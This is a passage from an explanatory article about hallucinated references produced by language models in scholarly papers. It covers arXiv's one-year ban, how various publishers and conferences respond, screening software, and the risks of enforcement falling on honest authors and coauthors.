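Naddaf and Quill describe a rule that the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini proposed in March 2026, based on the purpose a reference serves. In a literature review or a study of citations, the cited works are the data. If a non-existent work directly supports the findings of such a paper, Resnik and Hosseini would treat it as data fabrication, a form of misconduct. This rule leaves room for the board's view of background references and addresses Dietterich's concern where references are the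 evidence. It also suggests that a corrupted author list is less serious, because readers can still find the paper and check its contents. The people left off the list still lose credit, so the journal should correct it even if the argument is sound.

*HalluCitation Matters* found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from one conference, EMNLP 2025. According to the study, accepting such papers harms a conference's credibility, even if each paper's own results are sound.

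### Bans, rejections and screening

Dietterich announced on the social network X that arXiv will ban authors for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they left a language model's output unchecked. 404 Media lists the examples given: hallucinated references, comments from the model left in the text, and a note telling the authors to replace made-up data with real numbers. After the ban, any new submission "must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue". Dietterich called it a "one-strike" rule. A section chair has to confirm each decision, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

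arXiv had punished breaches of its code of conduct before, but Dietterich told Nature that it had no standard sanctions. Tay notes that the announcement was a thread on X and not a formal page on arXiv's website, although Dietterich confirmed the policy in the interview.

Conferences and publishers have their own rules, most of which Naddaf and Quill collected in April 2026:

| Organisation | Response to a hallucinated reference in a submission |
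|---|---|
| arXiv | One-year ban, then only work already accepted after peer review |
| ICLR 2026 | Rejection |
| Springer Nature | Withdrawal of the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Possible rejection, or revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | Clarification from the author for minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejection, with no resubmission |

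The same mistake can therefore have very different consequences, even at journals from the same publisher. One editor at Taylor & Francis, which publishes Johnston's journal, might bar an author from resubmitting, while another of the publisher's journals might only require a revision.

Publishers are also buying or building software to find these references. IOP Publishing checks submissions to all the journals it owns with a tool from the company Grounded AI. Frontiers has its own program, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some of these problems turn out to be harmless.

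Most of these rules concern works that do not exist, and it is unclear how they apply to a citation that lists false authors for a real paper. The Next Web describes arXiv's examples as references that match no real publication. ChatGPT's QSYM citation has a real title, venue and year, so it might not trigger a ban even though all five names are wrong. Authors who want to avoid a penalty will probably run a checker before submitting, but one that looks only for titles would miss the false names.

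The rules also do little to stop invented authors in bylines. If a publisher bans "Elena Vasquez", the same person can submit the next paper as "Priya Sharma". Preventing this requires an identity check, such as an ORCID sign-in or a message to an institutional address, but those checks mostly show that somebody controls an account. Publishers have described the results of their reference screening much more fully than how identity checks affect the use of invented authors.

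### Do the penalties work?

It is too early to judge arXiv's ban, because the data in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and in the *Lancet* audit end before the announcement. A fair test would compare the change in arXiv's rate of false references after May 2026 with the change over the same period on a similar preprint server that has no such penalty. Without that comparison, improvements in the models could make the ban look effective.

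Enforcement will be difficult because volunteers moderate arXiv, and its new papers contained an estimated 3,350 non-existent references in August 2025 alone. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports criticism that the ban can't be enforced. Another critic told Nature that banned researchers would publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that other platforms need to act too, and that arXiv shouldn't accept irresponsible work just because it might be published elsewhere.

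In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinations, but GPTZero still found false references in 53 accepted papers. Nobody knows how many other papers with false references the reviewers stopped.

Some evidence suggests that publishers' screening helps. Joe Shockman, head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published papers. But his company sells the tool, and the journals that try it may be those with the worst problem. Editors also reject many weak manuscripts for other reasons. Most hallucinated references in accepted biology preprints remain in the journal versions, so journals may keep out many false references by rejecting whole manuscripts while correcting very few in the papers they publish.

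### The risk to honest authors

In a joint analysis with Grounded AI, Naddaf and Quill screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspect references were genuine. The other 13 were unclear, partly because they cited non-English regional journals or contained mistakes that a person could easily have made. An editor who penalized all 100 because the software flagged them would have been wrong in at least 22 cases. ICLR's false alarms over translated titles suggest that researchers who cite work in other languages face the same risk.

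Checking by hand greatly reduces this risk. Denny and colleagues classified only a small fraction of their suspicious references as hallucinated, because they had to be able to show that details in a reference were false. arXiv sets a similarly high standard by requiring "incontrovertible" evidence, but moderators need time to apply it.

Even after confirming that a cited work doesn't exist, a reader can't tell from the citation how it got into the paper. Someone who copied "The art of writing a scientific article" from another reference list in 2017 made the same visible mistake as someone who pastes in a reference invented by a chatbot today. Both failed to check the source, but arXiv's rule penalizes authors for not checking the output of a language model. Without other evidence of AI use, a moderator would have to guess which had happened.

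The ban can also be unfair when a paper has several authors. arXiv's code of conduct makes each author fully responsible for the whole paper, regardless of who or what wrote it. If the ban follows the same principle, a doctoral student who ran the experiments could lose access to arXiv for a year because a coauthor asked a chatbot to format the references. This would give every author a reason to check the references, which may be what arXiv wants. But the penalty could do the most harm to someone who had no part in the error and whose career depends on posting new work quickly.
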